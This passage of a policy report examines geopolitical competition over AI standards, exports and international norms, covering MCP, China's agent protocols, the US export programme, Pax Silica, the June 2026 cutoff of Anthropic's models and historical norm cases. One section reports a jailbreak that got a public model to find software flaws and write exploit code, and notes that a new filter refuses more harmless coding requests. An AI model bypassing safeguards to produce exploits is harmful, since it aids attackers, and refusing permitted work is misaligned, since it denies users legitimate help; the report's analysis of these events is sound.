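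GSM spread far beyond Europe, and by the late 2000s it and its successors served roughly four-fifths of the world's mobile users. Coordination among European countries gave it a large early market, which made handsets cheaper and let customers use their phones abroad. Much of its later growth came from the mechanism Arthur described, in which each adoption of a technology makes it more attractive to the next adopter. The European companies Nokia and Ericsson prospered, even though the American company Bell Labs had pioneered much of the work on cellular networks.

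But competition in the United States also produced a valuable alternative, Qualcomm's method for letting many phones share the same frequencies. It lost to GSM in the 1990s, but the next generation of standards, including Europe's, used the same basic technique. GSM is therefore good evidence that coordination can spread a technology, but weaker evidence that it leads to the best one.

The claim that China won the contest over 5G standards usually rests on patents. Huawei has declared more patents essential to 5G than any other company, but companies make these declarations themselves and nobody checks most of them. A well-known dispute over error-correcting codes ended in a compromise in 2016, when 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile specifications, chose Huawei's preferred code for control signals and one backed by Qualcomm and others for users' data.

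South Korea and the United States launched commercial 5G services in April 2019, about seven months before China, which then built the largest network. Huawei earns royalties from the 5G standard and gained experience by helping to write it. However, Ericsson and Nokia build equipment to the same specifications, so Huawei's success gives China little control over other countries' networks.

An earlier Chinese effort shows that a committee's approval isn't enough to get a standard adopted abroad. China developed its own standard for third-generation phones, TD-SCDMA, which the ITU accepted as one of several in 2000. China Mobile built a huge network with it, but almost nobody used it outside China.

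### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the clearest example in AI of a standard that came from use. It gives AI applications a common way to reach outside data and tools, such as a calendar or a company's database. Without one, connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 pieces of software. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs a single connection, or 110 in total.

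By December 2025, more than 10,000 public MCP servers (programs that make a tool or data available) were active, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had adopted MCP. The protocol had spread in about a third of the time EN 18286 took to gain legal effect.

The MCP case supports only part of the speed-first account. Being early clearly helped, because each new tool made MCP more attractive to the next developer. But Anthropic had far fewer users than OpenAI in 2024, so market dominance does not explain MCP's success. Rivals could use the protocol freely, and Anthropic later donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. If Anthropic had insisted on control, only its own customers might have used the protocol.

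The foundation is not perfectly neutral. The Stack reports that eight members, all American companies, each paid $350,000 for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". Anthropic says that MCP's maintainers will keep making its technical decisions. Either way, American companies have more say over the protocol than anyone else, but the American government has no such advantage. Its own work on standards for agents began more than a year after MCP's release.

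### Are standards for agents splitting?

NIST is trying to encourage industry to write standards and open protocols for AI agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among its aims. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) includes another aim, American leadership in international standards bodies. ANSI is the US member of ISO, and Büthe and Mattli found that American companies rarely asked ANSI for help.

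China announced its own protocol in June 2026 as part of a seven-part series of technical documents on connecting agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) says more than 70 companies and other organisations helped write the series. In the ministry's view, MCP and A2A, Google's protocol for agents to work together, have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet industry's needs. One part of the series covers how agents call outside tools, as MCP does.

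China's series of standards for AI agents is voluntary for now. But Chinese officials plan to make the part on identity codes mandatory after trials, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, thinks foreign agents may soon need a Chinese-standard identity code to operate in China. It also expects China to propose its protocols to ISO, IEC and the ITU. The timing would make sense, because there is no international consensus on agents' identities yet.

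Chinese companies have not abandoned the American-led protocols, however. Huawei joined MCP's foundation in February 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reports that Alibaba joined in August. By October, Alibaba was contributing to the foundation's projects. Chinese companies have good reason to support both systems, since their software has to work for foreign customers too.

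A partial split therefore looks most likely. Agents in both countries will probably be able to reach the same tools, directly or through translation software. They may still need different identities, because translation software cannot supply a registration that only an approved Chinese provider can issue. China can require its system at home, but its experience with TD-SCDMA suggests that a large home market won't be enough to make other countries adopt its system.

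### What connection standards leave open

An agent can use MCP to open a patient's medical records or send a payment, but people still have to decide whether it should. When EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026, they banned AI systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A connection protocol could not have settled whether to ban these systems, because an image generator can connect to other software the same way whether or not its pictures are legal.

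Technical choices can still make some policies easier to carry out. Under the Chinese series, registration providers assign each agent a unique code so that officials can trace the agent's actions and suspend it if necessary. Governments that adopt the same codes could use them for different purposes, such as catching fraudsters or finding their critics.

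## How exported AI systems bring influence, and how it is lost

Laws and standards spread as texts that any government can copy. Chips, models and cloud services bring influence in another way, because the country that supplies them can later stop. Influence through exports is part of American strategy. President Trump's 2025 order on AI exports, quoted by the news site CyberScoop, is meant to spread American "technologies, standards, and governance models" worldwide. In June 2026, however, his administration cut foreigners off from two of the best American models, and buyers saw the risk of depending on the United States.

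### From supply to influence

In theory, a country gains influence by exporting AI because foreign hospitals, banks and ministries build their work around its companies' chips, models and services until replacing them would be expensive. The supplier or its government can then attach conditions to further supply, such as who may use the chips or which other companies the buyer may deal with.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wanted American chips, so it agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. The United States had changed one company's choice of suppliers but not the laws of the United Arab Emirates.

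How much a supplier can demand depends on what it sells:

| What the buyer has | What the supplier can do later |
|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse repairs, upgrades and the next generation, though the old chips keep working |
| A model on the supplier's servers | End access within hours |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Keep its next model closed, but not take back the old one |

A supplier has little influence if buyers can get something nearly as good elsewhere. It can also lose influence when buyers arrange a second source, which they are more likely to do if the first seems unreliable. Suppose a hospital group would lose €5 million if its AI service stopped for three weeks, and keeping a second supplier ready would prevent that loss for €200,000 a year. The backup is worth buying if the chance of a cutoff is above 4 percent a year. A manager who put the chance at 1 percent would not buy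 it, but would if seeing a cutoff raised that estimate to 10 percent.

The hospital group can stay with its first supplier and may keep paying it as much as before, but a threat to end the service would no longer worry it much. A country's AI exports can therefore hold steady while the influence they bring declines.

### The American export programme

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the whole AI stack. Consortia of companies had until 30 June 2026 to propose packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. They submitted 78 proposals, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that this was three times what officials had expected, and that some officials worried about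 having too few staff for the work.

On 16 November the department chose the first 33 consortia and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the packages. The chosen consortia get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Salesforce's package combines its own cloud service and data tools with AI agents that run partly on other companies' models.

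The consortia still have to find customers. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that selection brings government support but no export contract. A second route, open since 30 November, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering every layer of the AI stack. This should suit buyers who want American chips but already have a model they like.

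Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that officials could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The programme would then improve the government's statistics without increasing its influence. It is too early to tell, since the first consortia have had their status for only a few weeks.

### Pax Silica

The diplomatic side of the American effort is Pax Silica, a group of countries seeking secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI with less dependence on China. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg of the State Department launched it on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. It now includes 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Canada and Mexico are not members.

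Pax Silica has so far produced more signatures than projects. Its organisers hope to combine money from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala in an investment fund. They also plan to speed AI goods through ports with Pax Pass, starting in Panama. Bean says the request to Congress for Pax Pass is $50 billion, which seems a lot for a pilot. He supports the initiative but finds few tangible results, and warns that partners will lose interest if they see no clear benefits.

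At a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They expressed support for "pro-innovation regulation" and said they would explore exporting "our AI stack" together. Helberg told the summit that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

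MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That is a fair account of what Washington wanted, but the declaration's wording is much softer. The governments "express our desire" to follow such an approach, but they don't promise to repeal any laws or to avoid passing new ones.

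### What China offers

China's main AI export is open-weight models, which are free to download. Its companies publish the best ones and charge less than American companies for running them. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere how these models could help their economies. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) compares the approach to China's exports of cheap solar panels and electric cars, which set standards in practice as they took over markets.

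China also trains people from other countries. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes trainees from Indonesia and Laos at a college in Suzhou, who learn about industrial automation along with the Chinese view of AI. The United States sponsors similar courses in Burkina Faso that use American technology. The influence of this training may outlast any one model, because engineers tend to recommend the tools they know.

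An open-weight model is attractive because nobody can switch it off, but that also gives the Chinese government little leverage over its users. The government would have more power over customers who rent Alibaba's cloud or buy Huawei's chips. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese partnerships lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure. That worry is reasonable for data centres but weaker for an open-weight model that a ministry runs on its own computers.

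A model's answers can still reflect its maker's views. Capelouto gives the example of an economic agency that studies chip policy with a DeepSeek-based assistant, whose answers about Taiwan might lean towards Beijing's position. Users can retrain an open model to remove such a slant, if they notice it.

Past dependence on China has not decided governments' choices either. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but Tanzania is developing a model that start-ups can build with either Chinese or American AI. The head of its technology commission thinks "America leads the pack". Cameroon is testing a model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Singapore, a founding participant in Pax Silica, is among the governments Capelouto describes as less worried about using Chinese AI.

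American companies have noticed the appeal of open models. The newsletter The State of AI describes a July 2026 industry letter arguing that American leadership will depend on an open ecosystem that spreads into every sector, not on which company has the best model at a given moment.

### Foreign use and foreign rules

Published figures on foreign use measure different things, and most of the useful ones cover 2025. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* counted visits to chatbot websites in 135 countries. The Chinese services' share rose from about 3 percent to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but by August American services again had more than 90 percent of visits. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 DeepSeek had 56 percent of the market in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, and that its use in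 Africa was two to four times the level in other regions.

China looks stronger when measured by downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Website visits don't capture companies that run a Chinese model on their own computers, while download counts include many people who hardly use the model. The United States probably leads by a wide margin among ordinary users, and China is much stronger among developers who want to adapt a model.

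There is no well-documented case of a country changing its AI law because its people or companies used another country's models. A near example is the joint statement India signed with the United States in February 2026. According to Helberg, quoted in the Lokmat Times, it promised "regulatory regimes that advance technological innovation". But India had already decided in November 2025 that it did not need a separate AI law, so the promise did not require it to change its law.

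The EU is a harder test because it does have a strict law and relies heavily on American technology. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June that the EU was joining the American-led group. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, so joining had not stopped it from applying European rules to American companies.

China has had some success in influencing international rules, but mostly by taking part in the committees that write them. Capelouto reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition, which many developing countries then adopted. A country could adopt those standards without using a Chinese language model.

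### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies, most of them through Project Glasswing.

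Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that Amazon took the finding to the White House.

An administration official explained the government's reasons in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. The jailbreak alarmed officials, who tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. They wanted to keep the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which they thought might take a few weeks.

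On 12 June, Anthropic received the order, which required it to obtain a licence from the Commerce Department before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

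The order also caused trouble for companies that had built the models into their own tools. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might unintentionally export a controlled model if a foreign employee used it or if internal software sent it requests automatically.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, while foreign partners kept waiting. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

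Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model tried could write the same attack code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that the American government cannot withdraw. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

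### How allies reacted

Politicians in Europe were angry and embarrassed. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The EU had a particular grievance because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away days later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

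At first, Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions from the cutoff, according to Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*. At the G7 summit in France the following week, Lutnick proposed privileged access to new models for "trusted partners", as CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, reported. The cutoff probably increased American influence for a short time, because it made trusted-partner status more valuable.

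Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school told Nolan that this sort of control might bring leverage at first but later lead allies to depend less on American AI. Allies had already started trying to reduce that dependence. Kerry counts about 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, which are meant to give a country its own models, chips or data centres. Those projects reflect years of worry, and the June order cannot explain most of them.

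The EU's largest plan also came before the order. On 3 June the Commission had proposed a package that aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years and a tripling of data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission has not settled who will pay. Only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control, and the economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky did respond directly to the cutoff, but only with a proposal that the EU share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

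There is also no firm evidence that customers switched suppliers. Capelouto believes the cutoff helped China by making other countries want more independence from the United States, but gives no figures. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale listed government actions as a risk to its revenue and reputation, but companies have to disclose such risks whether or not customers have left. Even a clear rise in the use of Chinese models after June would be hard to attribute to the cutoff, because Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong and fairly cheap model, in July.

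Governments did not abandon American-led projects. Nine new parties joined Pax Silica on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), while their citizens were still locked out of Fable 5. The group is non-binding, though, so a government could join and still look for a second supplier.

### Was the order justified?

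The government had a stronger case on 12 June than two weeks later. Anthropic had held back the first Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability, and now somebody had got past the safeguards on a public version of its successor. Nobody outside the company could be sure that the jailbreak was as limited as Anthropic said. If it had worked for serious attacks, criminals could have used it while officials argued about procedure. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

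But restricting the model by nationality made little sense as a safety measure. The same wording would have worked for an American criminal, and the order did not forbid Americans to use the model. It also cut off foreign security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws. Officials may have chosen export controls because they had few other ways to compel a company. Executive Order 14409 had created only a voluntary review.

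The secrecy was harder to defend. Officials could have kept the jailbreak confidential and still published what kind of evidence leads to a restriction, how long one can last and how a company gets it lifted. Without that information, a foreign bank cannot estimate the chance of another cutoff, and other American developers do not know how to avoid one. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the order showed the export programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to those making decisions. That goes too far, since the department later chose 33 consortia, but the two policies worked against each other in June.

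The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump had called the company "woke", so foreign buyers could have attributed the order to a feud. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer suggested that the order could prove a one-off, though he expected companies to plan for losing a layer of their stack. Within about two weeks, however, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, DW reported. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, so the request gave its customers reason to worry too.

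### The comparison with Snowden

Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked documents about NSA surveillance in 2013, expects the Anthropic cutoff to do similar harm. Early reports wrongly claimed that the NSA was tapping directly into American internet companies' servers. President Obama then reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The administration later declassified many documents and, in 2014, added safeguards for foreigners. Distrust lasted anyway, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

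The comparison works well for politics and law. In both cases, a national security decision hurt companies that were not responsible for it and treated allies much like adversaries. Both decisions also strengthened a European campaign for independence that was already under way.

Distrust of American technology had less effect on sales. In August 2013 the think tank ITIF estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. Some customers did leave, including the German government, which ended a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon in 2014. But Europeans bought more American technology despite their distrust. By Synergy Research Group's count, European cloud providers' share of their own market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google grew.

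AI customers may behave differently from cloud customers in 2013. Snowden's documents revealed spying that most customers had never noticed, whereas the Anthropic order stopped a service that people were using at work. Customers in 2013 also had no cloud provider of similar quality outside the United States, while in 2026 they can often switch easily to a Chinese model only months behind the best American ones. On the other hand, the cutoff lasted less than three weeks, and guarding against another is cheaper than guarding against spying, because a customer can keep a backup model.

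### What one episode can prove

The June order showed that the American government can cut off foreign users of a frontier model within hours, and that it is willing to do this to allies. European officials had talked about this possibility in speeches, but until then it was only a theory. One example is enough for a buyer to start paying for a backup.

One episode cannot show how much trade the United States will lose. Tariffs, Trump's demand for Greenland and the price of American models were all pushing customers in the same direction, and we cannot observe what they would have done without the order. The first good evidence will probably come from contracts. If large foreign customers who renew in 2027 keep their American models but start to require a second supplier, exports may hardly fall, but Washington will still have lost some of its influence.

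## How international norms are agreed and adopted

Exports give a government leverage over its customers, but a norm also has to apply to rivals and countries that buy nothing from it. There is little evidence from earlier technologies that whoever builds one first gets to write its rules. In AI diplomacy so far, a meeting's host country has usually shaped the text more than the country with the best models has.

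### How a norm spreads

The standard account comes from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They divide the life of a norm into three stages:

1. **Emergence.** People who care about an issue, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for armies to treat the wounded and medical staff as neutral. He needed an organisation to work through, and helped to found what became the Red Cross.
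2. **Cascade.** Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others follow quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens. They want foreign approval and do not want to stand out.
3. **Internalisation.** People stop arguing about the norm. Few governments now debate whether women should vote.

Many norms emerge but never spread widely. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely starts to spread rapidly, or "cascade", before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed, and another 48 or so followed in the next twenty years. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

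The one-third figure is a pattern from a few campaigns, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model (1978) does show why a tipping point can exist, though. Suppose that one of ten governments will adopt a rule unprompted, a second will adopt it once one other has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten will end up adopting it. But if the second government waits for two others instead of one, only the first adopts the rule, even though the remaining eight are as willing to follow as before.

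It matters which states adopt a norm as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines, and both came to support the treaty in 1997. A state can also be critical because others admire it, as many admired South Africa under Nelson Mandela.

A norm cascade can happen without the support of every powerful state. The United States, Russia and China all opposed the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and Petrova argues that such opposition can help new norms spread if campaigners and sympathetic governments use it well. But the landmine ban has since weakened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

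That problem would be worse for AI. A landmine ban protects civilians in any country that follows it, but a rule on testing frontier models would protect few people if 150 countries without frontier developers adopted it and the United States and China did not. Those two countries are critical states for almost any norm about frontier models, though not for one about how schools use chatbots, for example.

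### Signing is not the same as changing

A government can sign an international text without changing what it does. The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence lets each country that ratifies it choose how to deal with private companies. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but the Dutch government's treaty database shows no ratification by either. The EU ratified in May 2026, which probably changed little because the AI Act already covered much of what the treaty covers.

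Governments also change their behaviour without signing anything. Britain refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit, but it tests more frontier models than most of the countries that signed. California, New York and the EU have all set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, although no summit text required them to.

The best evidence that a norm works is a government doing something inconvenient because others expect it to, and such cases are hard to find for AI. Both critical states have some form of pre-release review, but they adopted it for different reasons and mostly look for different dangers.

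### Nuclear weapons: first, but unable to set the rules

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. If a technical lead lets a country write the international rules, the United States had about as good a chance to do so as any country has had.

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would send inspectors to any country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working.

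The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order, with a ban on the weapons first and controls later. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to admit inspectors and stop work on its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Most members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

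The American lead was part of the difficulty. A country that is far ahead asks its rival to give up something the rival does not have yet, in exchange for a promise to disarm later. The further ahead the country is, the worse that bargain looks to the rival. In August 1946, Congress also passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Britain built its own and tested it in 1952.

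Lasting rules on nuclear weapons came only after rivals had caught up with the United States. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and no prospect of getting any, began pressing the UN for a treaty against their spread. By the end of 1964 five countries had tested a bomb, and the American and Soviet governments were both worried about who would be next. The two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

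Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty gave them a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, which several of them had fought for during the drafting. France and China joined only in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

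Having the bomb clearly helped the United States write the treaty, since it was one of the two countries that drafted it, but having the bomb first did not help in any obvious way. A fear that both leaders shared produced the agreement. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to open in September 2026 resembles the bargaining of 1967 more than Baruch's offer.

### Embryo research: first, with a good rule

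The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos outside the body, and scientists wanted to study them. The British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. In 1984 the committee proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins.

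The rule also protected the research. In February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned it, though the bill ran out of time. In 1990 Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into law and created a regulator to license each project. The limit then spread through national laws and scientific guidelines. China put it into guidelines in 2003, the main international society of stem-cell scientists followed in 2006, and about a dozen countries had it in law by 2016. Germany instead banned the research.

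Britain was first with the technology and also governed it well, so this case seems to support both views. The American experience suggests that governance mattered more. A US government ethics board proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock, but the government let the board lapse the following year and never turned its proposal into federal law. Britain built an institution around the limit that others could copy.

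The 14-day limit also had advantages that AI rules lack. It is a single number, which fits Finnemore and Sikkink's suggestion that clear and specific norms spread more easily. It also barely restricted research for three decades, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for 14 days, whereas a rule on frontier models would restrict somebody's work from the first day. In 2016 two teams came close to the limit and stopped at 13 days. Some scientists then began asking for a longer limit, and in 2021 the stem-cell society relaxed its guidelines.

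### How far the two cases go

Baruch's failure disproves the claim that the first country always writes the rules, but two cases, nuclear weapons and embryo research, can't show how often the first country does so. People remember these cases partly because they produced lasting rules, while technologies on which governments never agreed leave no treaty to study.

Other causes also make it hard to isolate the effect of a technical lead. Stalin might have rejected any American plan in 1946, so Baruch's failure may reflect the Cold War, or the veto clause, more than the limits of such a lead. Britain in 1984 had respected scientists and a legal system that many countries already drew on. Its embryo research had no military value, so no rival government feared falling behind.

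A case in which the first mover governed badly helps separate the two explanations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and China made such experiments a crime. Being first influenced the norm, but the resulting norm was against what He had done. However, his was a rogue experiment, and a government that deliberately deployed a technology would defend it more strongly.

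### The texts on AI

Since 2023 governments have produced a long series of statements on AI. Almost none of them bind anybody.

| Forum | Date | Who took part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU on the ministers' statement; 16 companies on a separate pledge | None |
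| Paris summit | February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; the US and Britain refused to sign | None |
| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | 6–7 July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signed 16 July 2026 | 29 states at first, 38 by November | A treaty, in force after three ratifications |
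| G20 ministers' statement | 2 September 2026 | The ministers who attended | None |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed 30 November 2026 | Nobody yet | No agreed text |

Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold for a norm cascade is a third of the UN's members, or 65 states, and the New Delhi declaration passed it. No cascade of new behaviour followed, because the declaration contains few commitments that a government could be shown to have broken. Counting signatures is a useful measure for a norm like women's suffrage, because anyone can check whether women have the vote, but not for a promise to make AI trustworthy.

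Britain shaped the 2023 Bletchley summit even though it had no AI law and no home-owned frontier developer (Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company). It did so by moving early and choosing a narrow subject, the dangers of frontier models, on which American and Chinese officials could both sign a declaration. France and India, which chaired the Paris summit together, widened the subject to jobs, access and the environment. The United States had the world's best models but could only decline to sign the Paris statement. It signed at New Delhi, by which time the text contained little for it to object to.

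The pledge companies made in Seoul came closest to changing behaviour. Sixteen developers, including one from China, promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. Since some already did so, the pledge probably spread an existing practice.

**The United Nations.** Countries without frontier AI developers led most of the UN's work. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, and the General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the dialogue's first session in Geneva. The negotiators won everyone's agreement partly by asking for little, and they left out military AI.

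The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies in its first report because they thought that would politicise the evidence. That may make the panel more credible as a source of facts, but others will have to turn those facts into rules. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

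Before the meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A country that wants to lead these governments therefore has to offer them more tangible help than safety testing.

China's offer, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), fits that demand. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. A year later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai with representatives of the other founding states, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The founding states included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (Digital Policy Alert) also lists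 Brazil and South Africa. Seven more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

On 6 November, China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. He added that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

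The prospect of help probably explains the membership better than China's technical strength does, since China is behind the United States. But that strength is still relevant, because few other countries have good models to share. China's domestic rules seem to have played little part. Most signatories had no reason to think they were joining China's system of content tests.

The United States held the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2026. The G20 ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, produced the text closest to American preferences. In a statement (G20, 2026), the ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), under which governments should apply existing rules where they can, write new ones only to fill gaps,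 and consider what they lose by delaying adoption. Neither document mentions testing frontier models before release.

*G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (IANS, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "all 20 countries" had agreed. The G20 has 21 members, counting the EU and the African Union, and Trump had announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa. The ministers claimed to speak only for those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

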